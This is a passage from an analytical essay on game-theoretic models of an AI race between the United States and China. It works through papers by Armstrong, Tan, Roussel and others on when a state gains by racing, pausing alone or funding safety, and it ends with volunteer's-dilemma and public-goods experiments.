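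Chinese leaders answer to public opinion less directly than American leaders do, and the Chinese public appears more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The question concerned everyday products and did not mention catastrophe, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even so, a Chinese leader who slowed AI for safety could probably not rely on public fear to make the sacrifice popular.

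## Why a shared loss may not slow a race

A government can fully account for the harm of extinction and still build dangerous AI if it expects a rival to build it anyway. In some models of such races, the racers are more careful when the potential catastrophe is worse, while in one model its severity makes no difference. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what happens if one side holds back.

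### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

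A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety a little is more likely to win, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

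safety = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if the result is 1 or more. They take fewer risks when μ is high, because skill then matters more than haste. They take more risks when enmity is high or there are many competitors.

What the teams know also affects the danger. The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
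|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows every other's capability, close races are dangerous because a leader with a small lead must cut safety to stay ahead. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

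The model always values a disaster at 0, which makes it hard to see the effect of a worse disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a safe rival 0 and a disaster −1. Losing is then halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.5. If the disaster is worth −9 instead, e is only 0.1. For two teams that know each other's capability, this change cuts the risk of disaster from 23 to 5 per cent. The greater shared loss makes these teams more careful, but the expected loss from disaster still rises from 0.23 to 0.44 of the value of winning.

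In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so states remain careful. States that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, except when luck matters so little that a small lead is likely to decide the race. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind. By the time it learned its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that greater average harm from a disaster never lowers expected safety and may raise it.

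### How the loss cancels

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that the size of the loss has no effect on the decision to race. He considers two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe and each player suffers the loss L. Their expected payoffs are:

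Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)L − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)L

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff exceeds the second. Both contain the term −(1 − π)L, so it disappears from the comparison, which leaves

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

If second place is worth nothing, this becomes V > I/π. Suppose the AI is worth 10, costs 1 to deploy and has a 0.8 chance of being safe. With a loss of 100, the leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower expects −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead and get −13 than follow and get −20. With a loss of 1,000, the payoffs are −193 and −200, so leading is still better by 7.

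The pre-emption threshold is the value of V at which a player would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. The break-even threshold is the value of V at which deployment is worthwhile in itself, after counting the player's own expected loss. If second place is worth nothing, the break-even threshold equals (I + (1 − π)L)/π.

| Loss to each player | Pre-emption threshold | Break-even threshold | Gap |
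|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 250 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region" because players in it deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. The gap equals the break-even threshold minus the pre-emption threshold, and it grows with the loss. His Proposition 3 reverses the subtraction, which gives the wrong sign. He places the current race between the United States and China inside the region as an illustration, without relying on estimates of V, L or π.

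The probability of catastrophe still matters, because an unsafe AI yields no prize. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the pre-emption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2.5. Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race, because it would mainly raise the players' estimates of L. It could also lower their estimates of π, but in the example those estimates would have to fall below 0.1 before the players gave up a prize worth 10.

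Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains, so destruction is a consequence of attacking, and a larger loss makes attacking less attractive. In his AI race, a player that refrains faces the same danger as one that deploys, so the Δp of refraining is zero.

A cost that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan suggests making developers post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. But the bond would have to be twice L to make the leader count both players' losses, and nobody could post that much against extinction. Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to be first. In the example, preventing deployment that leaves the two players worse off in total would require giving the follower 48.8 per cent of the prize if the loss is 100, and 49.9 per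 cent if it is 1,000. A state could offer its rival such a share without waiting for a treaty, but the rival would have to trust it to keep its promise after winning.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

The loss returns if a player thinks that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, as the heads of several AI companies have claimed. It then makes the player race sooner. When second place is worth nothing, the advantage of leading is

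π<sub>own</sub>V − I + (π<sub>own</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)L.

Suppose a player believes its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance. With no shared loss, the player deploys when V exceeds 1.25. With a loss of 5, the threshold falls to 0.625, and with a loss of 10 it falls to zero. If the loss is 100, deploying first lowers the player's expected loss from 30 to 20 at a cost of 1, so the player would deploy even if V were zero.

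If the player is right about both systems and the rival is certain to deploy, racing satisfies the privileged-group condition, with a Δp of 10 percentage points. But both rivals can believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Each then races faster as its fear of catastrophe grows, because it wants to prevent the other from causing one.

Rushing can also remove the safety advantage that justified racing. In Tan's model, π, the chance that a player's system is safe, rises with the time spent on safety research. If that chance would be 0.8 after full testing but only 0.6 after a rushed release, the player should compare 0.6 with the rival's 0.7. Racing would then raise the risk by 10 percentage points, and a larger loss would be a reason to hold back.

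### When the loss counts again

The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. To relax the first assumption, let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that otherwise neither deploys. If second place is worth nothing, the player prefers to deploy only when

πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)L.

The left side is R in the privileged-group condition, and (1 − r)(1 − π) on the right is the Δp of waiting. If r is 1, the right side is zero, so the size of the loss doesn't matter, as Tan found. If r is below 1, a large enough L is a reason to wait.

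The next table uses the same prize, loss and safety probability to show how likely the rival must be to deploy before racing is the better choice. The last column also subtracts 90 for losing to a rival whose AI is safe, since a state might fear subjugation nearly as much as destruction.

| Loss from catastrophe | Losing the race costs nothing | Losing the race costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 14% |
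| 1,000 | 96.5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 99.65% | 96% |

A player that faces a very large loss should therefore race only if it is almost sure that waiting would not stop its rival. Fear of defeat makes it race on much weaker evidence, especially when defeat seems nearly as bad as catastrophe. Having more rivals also makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. If each of five rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

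Several writers argue that each side's best choice in the AI race depends on what its rival does, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. A 10 per cent risk is enough if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

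Two RAND publications also suggest that the danger could favor cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, though they may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

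Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice countries face before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. This describes the difference fairly, but it assumes the most important point, that the rival will keep accelerating. A country that has started racing can still slow down if its rival does, and nothing in the payoffs shows that it won't. The stag hunt still gives a government little reason to slow down alone, because if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, however much it would prefer that both stopped.

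Tan's thresholds compare leading with following only at the moment when somebody deploys, so they also leave out what both players might gain by waiting. He cites an earlier model of research races, by Helen Weeds, in which two firms both delay because the technology is so uncertain, and race only once its prospects are clearer. He leaves the value of waiting in an AI race to future research.

A lead can make waiting worthwhile even if the rival never intends to stop. Tan accepts that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind may ignore the pressure to deploy. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe after ten years of research, and safety continues to improve at the rate in his model. A leader with a two-year lead could spend nearly all of that time on more research, cut the risk that the AI is unsafe from 20 to about 14.5 per cent, and still deploy first. With a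 one-month lead, it could cut that risk by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The leader must also consider how its rival will act as the lead runs out. A lagging state that learns it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races, finds this less likely when the lagging state is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. In those cases, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Verification is therefore most reassuring when it shows that the rival is far behind.

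Tan, like Armstrong and colleagues, counts only the risk from the winner's AI, which leaves out the risk that a developer removes by stopping alone. If each system instead has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping one of the two cuts the total risk from 36 to 20 per cent. With a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 16 to the side that stops, more than the whole prize of 10, so it would do better to stop even if it were certain that its rival would continue.

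The same change can make the states less careful if both stay in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's system also adds to the danger, each state invests less in safety because its own precautions remove a smaller share of the total risk. A worse catastrophe can therefore give a state a strong reason to leave the race, while its rival's recklessness reduces the benefit of being careful if it stays. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* still counts only the danger from the winner's AI, but it lets a state make its own system safe by pausing, so the severity of a catastrophe again affects the state's choice.

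## When a state gains by pausing alone

A state may be able to pause for long enough to make its system safe and still win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues, models this possibility. It calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be, relative to the value of winning, before a pause serves a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. But its formulas are simple enough to check, and they suggest that a state with a comfortable lead is the most likely to be Olson's privileged member.

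### How the model works

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. If one wins safely, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

The leader starts with a capability gap g. Luck also matters, and σ measures how much. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

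1 / (1 + e<sup>−g/σ</sup>).

With no gap, each state has an even chance of winning. With a gap of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in the formula one of the two states always succeeds, so σ measures uncertainty about which state will.

If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state's AI has none. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's capability, because the state skips the safety work. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore pause while its rival races and still be 0.05 ahead.

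### How bad a catastrophe must be

Let q be the risk from racing, and z the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. When the rival pauses, the state does better to pause if

C > (W/q) × (1 − e<sup>−q/σ</sup>) × z − 1.

When the rival races, it does better to pause if

C > ((1 − q)W/q) × (e<sup>q/σ</sup> − 1) × z − 1.

The table shows these values for winner-takes-all stakes, a 15 per cent risk from racing and σ = 0.1, with the leader and the laggard 0.2 apart.

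| State | Rival | Chance of a safe win if it races | If it pauses | Risk of catastrophe if it races | If it pauses | C needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Pauses | 69% | 50% | 12.3% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Equal | Races | 42% | 18% | 15% | 12.3% | 8.9 |
| Leader | Pauses | 83% | 88% | 14.6% | 0% | None |
| Leader | Races | 75% | 62% | 15% | 5.7% | 1.35 |
| Laggard | Pauses | 32% | 12% | 5.7% | 0% | 3.6 |
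| Laggard | Races | 10% | 3% | 15% | 14.6% | 16.4 |

In the second row, a state that pauses alone lowers its chance of a safe win by about 24 percentage points (R in the privileged-group condition) and the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7 (Δp). Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good. A leader that pauses alone gives up only 13 points and cuts the risk by 9, so pausing can be worthwhile for it even if the catastrophe is much less bad. If the laggard also pauses, the leader should pause even if it fears catastrophe no more than defeat, since racing would make a safe win less likely.

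Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, the leader pauses while the laggard races, or each state does whatever it expects the other to do. They call the fourth outcome Trust, and it is the stag hunt again.

Two equal states race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in the Trust case, and a government that expects its rival to race should race too. There is no Trust case when the gap between the states is 0.2. Both states then race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does and the laggard does better to follow. The laggard would need a C of 16.4 to pause while the leader raced, but a leader that feared catastrophe that much would pause.

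In the middle range, the leader fits Olson's account of a member willing to supply the good alone. Its pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and the laggard also benefits from the lower risk. The world still faces a 5.7 per cent chance of catastrophe, more than a third of the original risk. Olson described this "exploitation" of the great by the small, but here the small member also causes the remaining danger.

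The same formulas determine how large a lead the leader needs. With σ at 0.1 and a gap below about 0.13, there are values of C at which the leader pauses only if it trusts the laggard to do the same. This Trust case disappears once the gap exceeds that threshold, which is slightly less than the 0.15 that a rival gains by racing.

### Why other models reject a lone pause

Tan's result, in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out, differs from this one because a state that waits in his model never wins, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In the newer model, a pausing state sometimes wins, and the world is then safe.

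If the pausing state has almost no chance of winning, the newer model gives nearly the same result as Tan's. For two equal states, the C needed to gain by pausing alone is 2.2 when σ is 0.2, 8.9 when it is 0.1, 53 when it is 0.05 and more than 5,000 when it is 0.02. When σ is this small, luck matters little and the extra speed from skipping safety work decides who wins, so the cautious state loses and its rival's AI is as dangerous as before. By contrast, a leader more than 0.15 ahead becomes more likely to win despite pausing as luck matters less. Tan's result therefore applies best to a close race near its end, and the newer model's to a state that has time left and can give up some of its lead.

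The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also rules out a lone pause, for a different reason. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets A and the second gets B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back if

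(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 2.4. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 5, each holds back as long as it expects the other to. But if its rival accelerates, a country expects 3.6 − c from holding back and 6 − c from accelerating too. Since c is subtracted from both payoffs, holding back alone is the worse choice however bad the catastrophe would be.

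This result follows because the model assigns both countries the full loss as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country then wins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would change the game's payoffs. In the example, a country would gain by holding back alone if the second accelerating country added more than 2.4 to the expected loss.

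Katzke and Futerman favour mutual restraint but show with an example why a state might refuse to pause alone. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that halves the chance of the worst outcome.

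The example depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose a Chinese system would also carry a 10 per cent risk of loss of control. Holding back then leaves a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, while building carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Leaving aside the gains from victory, the United States should hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. But if China were certain to build, the risk of extinction would be 10 per cent either way, and holding back would not be justified however much worse extinction was than Chinese dominance.

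### The size of the winner's advantage

A smaller winner's advantage, W, lowers the C at which a state gains by pausing alone. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 per cent of what a safe win is worth, the threshold for two equal states falls from 8.9 to 5.9. If W is 0.5, it falls to 3.9. With a gap of 0.2 between the states, the leader's threshold falls from 1.35 to 0.65 when W is 0.7, and to 0.18 when W is 0.5.

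Many advocates of racing put W close to 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar claim from President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

To dominate another nuclear power, the winner would have to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Some analysts think that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to intercept every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle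 to overcome. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because other states could respond to a gradual rise by building their own systems or interfering with the leader's.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, they point out, losing would be much less frightening, because other nations might catch up in time. The doubts do not all come from independent critics, since Dung is also an author of Roussel's preprint, and he and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the 2026 article with Matthew Rendall.

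Nobody can settle this dispute by observation before such a system exists, and states will act on what they believe. A government that overestimates W will race when it should pause. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

Espionage could erode the winner's advantage, W, but also the lead that makes a lone pause attractive. If theft halved W and closed a gap of 0.2, the leader's threshold would rise from 1.35 to 3.9. The leader would be less willing to pause alone, even though it would have less to lose from defeat.

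The thresholds are easier to judge in years of national income. If each life is valued at $7 million, the death of every American would cost about 80 years of national income. If winning the race would add five years of income and losing would cost five, extinction is 75 years worse than defeat and victory is 10 years better, so C is 75/10, or 7.5. That is high enough for a leader 0.2 ahead to pause alone, but not for an equal. The leader would race only if the gain from victory and the loss from defeat each exceeded about 22 years of income. An equal facing a racing rival would race if each exceeded about four years. But national income is a poor measure of what a country loses with its independence, and a government that valued independence as highly as survival would set C at zero and race.

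### The case against giving up the lead

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this argument and quotes a blunt version of it from Hunter Ash, who says that a country that falls behind cannot build its own system in retaliation once the winner has attacked.

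The model supports this objection when the two sides are level. A state that pauses while an equal rival races cuts its own chance of a safe win by more than half and removes less than a fifth of the risk. But the objection assumes the rival will race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and one company's investment plan does not show what Beijing will do. To pause at parity, the United States needs a C of 2.9 if it puts the chance of a Chinese race at 50 per cent, and a C of 5.0 if it puts the chance at 80 per cent.

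Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they call that assumption implausible and argue that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. The formulas leave out this influence. An American pause would remove more risk than they show if it made a Chinese race less likely, and less if it convinced Beijing that China could now win.

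Another objection is that a pause might not make AI safe. Proponents of racing argue that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems and may need their help with the research. If so, a pause would slow safety research too. If a paused state's AI still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the leader's threshold would rise from 1.35 to 2.5, and an equal's from 8.9 to 13.8.

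Racing also has dangers that a comparison of speed and control omits. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project able to defeat nuclear powers would give those powers reason to attack it before it was finished. A state could avoid that danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see how far the project had got, or thought they could win themselves. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, the state would have no reason to race. Rivals are unlikely to miss the progress of so large a project. If they thought they could win, the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals will keep pace if they can steal the leader's work and may attack if they cannot.

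A state's own racing creates this danger, so the state can avoid some of it by pausing even if its rival carries on. Suppose racing added a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control of the AI. Between equal rivals, the C needed for a state to gain by pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 3.2.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that winning the race could harm the winning country. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps a company or a few officials, would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, and American democracy might not survive. If so, winning is worth less to American citizens than to the people in charge of the project. A government that cared only about its citizens' interests would have more reason to pause than one that also valued power for its own sake.

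### How far the assumptions matter

Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 per cent on surveys of researchers. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, and choose a higher number to cover other disasters, such as permanent loss of human control. But if the risk includes milder disasters, C should not be based on extinction alone.

The model also links the risk to the speed gained by racing. The table compares this with a version in which racing adds 0.15 to capability whatever the risk. Each entry is the value of C needed for a state to gain by pausing while its rival races.

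| Risk from racing | Equal, speed rises with risk | Equal, speed fixed | Leader, speed rises with risk | Leader, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 32 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 15% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 21 | 3.1 | 4.3 | None |

A more dangerous race is harder to leave if taking more risk increases speed, and easier to leave if it doesn't. The preprint assumes that more risk does increase speed, without evidence of how much safety work slows development. Until someone measures that, the 1.35 and the 8.9 only illustrate how much a lead matters and are not estimates of when the United States or China should pause.

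More competitors make a lone pause less attractive. Extending the contest formula to three equal states raises the threshold from 8.9 to about 12. For a state that leads by 0.2, adding a second racing rival raises the threshold from 1.35 to 3.2, because either rival might overtake it.

The model also assumes that both states have the same C and know it. If one of two equal states instead puts C at 5 and the other at 1, the second will race whatever the first does. The first would pause alongside a cautious rival, but it would need a C of 8.9 to pause while the second races, so it races too. Rising concern about AI in one country therefore does not help much unless the other country shares it or is clearly behind. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments' fears are growing, but most of that evidence comes from the United States and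 its allies. They accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

In reality, a leading state could pause, watch its rival and resume if the rival came too close, so it would lose less by pausing than in a model where it chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would make sense until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from pre-empting the rival. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds and find that shared restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. In the earlier example with c at 1, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint holds if a country earns at least 0.16 more per round by sticking to it than by accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the country must earn at least 1.4 more. Restraint fails in both cases if accelerating brings better products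 and higher earnings before AGI arrives.

States also have more than two options. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than aim to win the race or restrict its pace. Such measures add to K, the direct cost of safety, but need not add much to R. A state could therefore gain by taking them alone even when C is too low to justify a pause, though they would do less about a rival's system that escapes its makers' control.

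Finally, the model assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds. That fits a winner powerful enough to stop everyone else, but not one with the smaller advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider possible. Suppose instead that the loser later builds its own AI, and that each racing state's system carries a 15 per cent risk whether it comes first or second. A lone pause then cuts the total risk from 27.8 to 15 per cent, whatever the size of the lead. Even if the winner still took the rest of the prize, an equal state would pause alone once C passed 1.6, and a leader 0.2 ahead would do so once C passed 0.8. Each would have more reason to pause than if the race ended with the first success, but more risk would remain, because one state's pause could not remove the danger from the other's system.

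## When several actors could each pay alone

A state with a long enough lead can gain by pausing regardless of what its rival does. For a best-shot good such as published safety research, the best choice depends on the rival. If the United States and China would each gain by funding the same research alone, each would gain more if the other funded it. Two willing suppliers may therefore each wait for the other and supply nothing, as Olson recognised.

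### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, reduced the problem to a simple game. Each of N actors decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost c. If at least one pays, everyone gets a benefit b. If nobody pays, nobody gets anything. Because b is larger than c, every actor is privileged in Olson's sense, but each should pay only if nobody else will. Diekmann (1993) later identified the choice facing two or more privileged actors as a case of this game.

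Suppose the actors can't agree on who should pay, and each abstains with the same probability q. An actor that pays gets b − c for certain. An actor that abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too. In equilibrium both choices must be worth the same, or every actor would switch to the better one:

b − c = b(1 − q<sup>N−1</sup>).

Solving for q gives

q = (c/b)<sup>1/(N−1)</sup>,

and nobody pays with probability q<sup>N</sup>.

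| Actors | Chance that each pays, cost ¼ of benefit | Chance that nobody pays, cost ¼ of benefit | Chance that nobody pays, cost 1/100 of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 29% | 17.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

Adding actors makes failure more likely, because each becomes so much less willing to pay that the extra actors don't make up for it. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this remains true even if only one of the volunteers has to bear the cost. But the chance of failure never exceeds the ratio of the cost to each actor's benefit. If the benefit to each is a hundred times the cost, the chance that nobody pays is below 1 per cent. The size of the loss from extinction therefore makes failure less likely, at least for low-cost measures.

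Experiments only partly match the formula. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that larger groups will more often end up without a volunteer, but *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments typically do not find this. The table may therefore exaggerate the harm of adding actors.

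### Unequal stakes and the order of moves

On the earlier figures, a $10 billion programme of AI safety measures is worth about $129 billion to the United States and $86 billion to China. With these unequal stakes, each must abstain just often enough to leave the other indifferent between paying and abstaining, so the United States abstains with probability 10/86, or 12 per cent, and China with probability 10/129, or 8 per cent. The probability that both abstain is less than 1 per cent.

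The whole $400 billion catastrophe programme is worth $646 billion to the United States and $430 billion to China, so each would still gain by paying for it alone. But the United States abstains 93 per cent of the time and China 62 per cent, so 58 per cent of the time neither pays. If China's benefit fell just below the cost and the United States knew it, the United States would certainly pay. A group with one privileged member can therefore be more likely to fund the programme than a group with two.

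In this equilibrium, the state with more to gain abstains more often, which few people would expect of governments. The game has N other equilibria, in each of which one actor supplies safety and the rest free-ride. When stakes are plainly unequal, the natural candidate to supply it is the actor with the most to gain, as in Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small. Diekmann cautions that actors usually can't reach such an outcome without coordination.

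The order of moves can also determine who pays, though it does not always favour the most willing actor. If the United States could commit first, and irrevocably, to not funding the research, China would do best to fund it. A first mover that instead starts paying publicly removes all doubt that the research will be funded, so the others have no need to pay.

If neither can commit itself, each may wait for the other to act. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that actors who can observe each other must decide how long to wait for someone else to volunteer. Suppose the research would cost either of two equal states 10, and each loses 5 for every year without it. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other state is likely enough to give in, and in equilibrium each gives in at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5 a year. The first state therefore gives in after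 one year on average. A greater danger increases the loss from delay and so shortens the wait, but a year is a long time if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

### A privileged group in the laboratory

Even a member who clearly gains by paying may pay too little. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put 81 people into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common fund. In normal groups, each token in the fund earned every member half a token, so a selfish player would give nothing. In privileged groups, one member earned one and a half tokens instead, and so profited from every token they gave, even if nobody else contributed.

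| Average tokens given per round | Normal groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, no punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Whole group, with punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Each ordinary member, no punishment | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Each ordinary member, with punishment | 15.7 | 9.3 |

Without punishment, the privileged groups did better, as Olson would expect. But the privileged members gave only 17 of their 20 tokens, and they gave less after rounds when the others gave little. Holding tokens back reduced their own earnings, and they apparently did it to discipline free riders.

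In some groups, players could also punish one another by spending one token to take three from another player. This nearly quadrupled giving in the normal groups and raised it by less than half in the privileged ones. Ordinary members who had given little responded less to punishment when their group had a privileged member. Reuben and Riedl think privileged and ordinary members disagreed about what was fair, since a large gift from someone who profits from it can look selfish. With punishment, the normal groups gave more than the privileged ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only six groups of each kind.

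If governments react in the same way, the United States might hold back on safety work because China was doing little, even if that work would leave the United States better off. American sanctions might also achieve less if Beijing thought Washington was acting only in its own interest. The experiment is less informative about research that one state can complete alone, because contributions to the fund were added together. Reuben and Riedl note that in theory a privileged group largely overcomes undersupply of a best-shot good.

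### Groups that must reach a target

Other experiments concern disasters that nobody can prevent alone. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group failed to collect €120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept.

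A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If everyone gives nothing and the chance of losing is 90 per cent, each expects to keep only €4. Giving is therefore better for all, provided the others give too. Even so, only about half of the groups reached the target at that risk. When the chance of loss was 10 per cent, a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, so the group had no financial reason to aim for the target.

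Groups did much better in a later experiment with the same rules. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, every group reached the target at the 90 per cent risk. The success rate evidently depends on who plays and on small details, such as what the contributions pay for. The visitors' contributions paid for tree planting, while those in 2008 paid for a newspaper advertisement.

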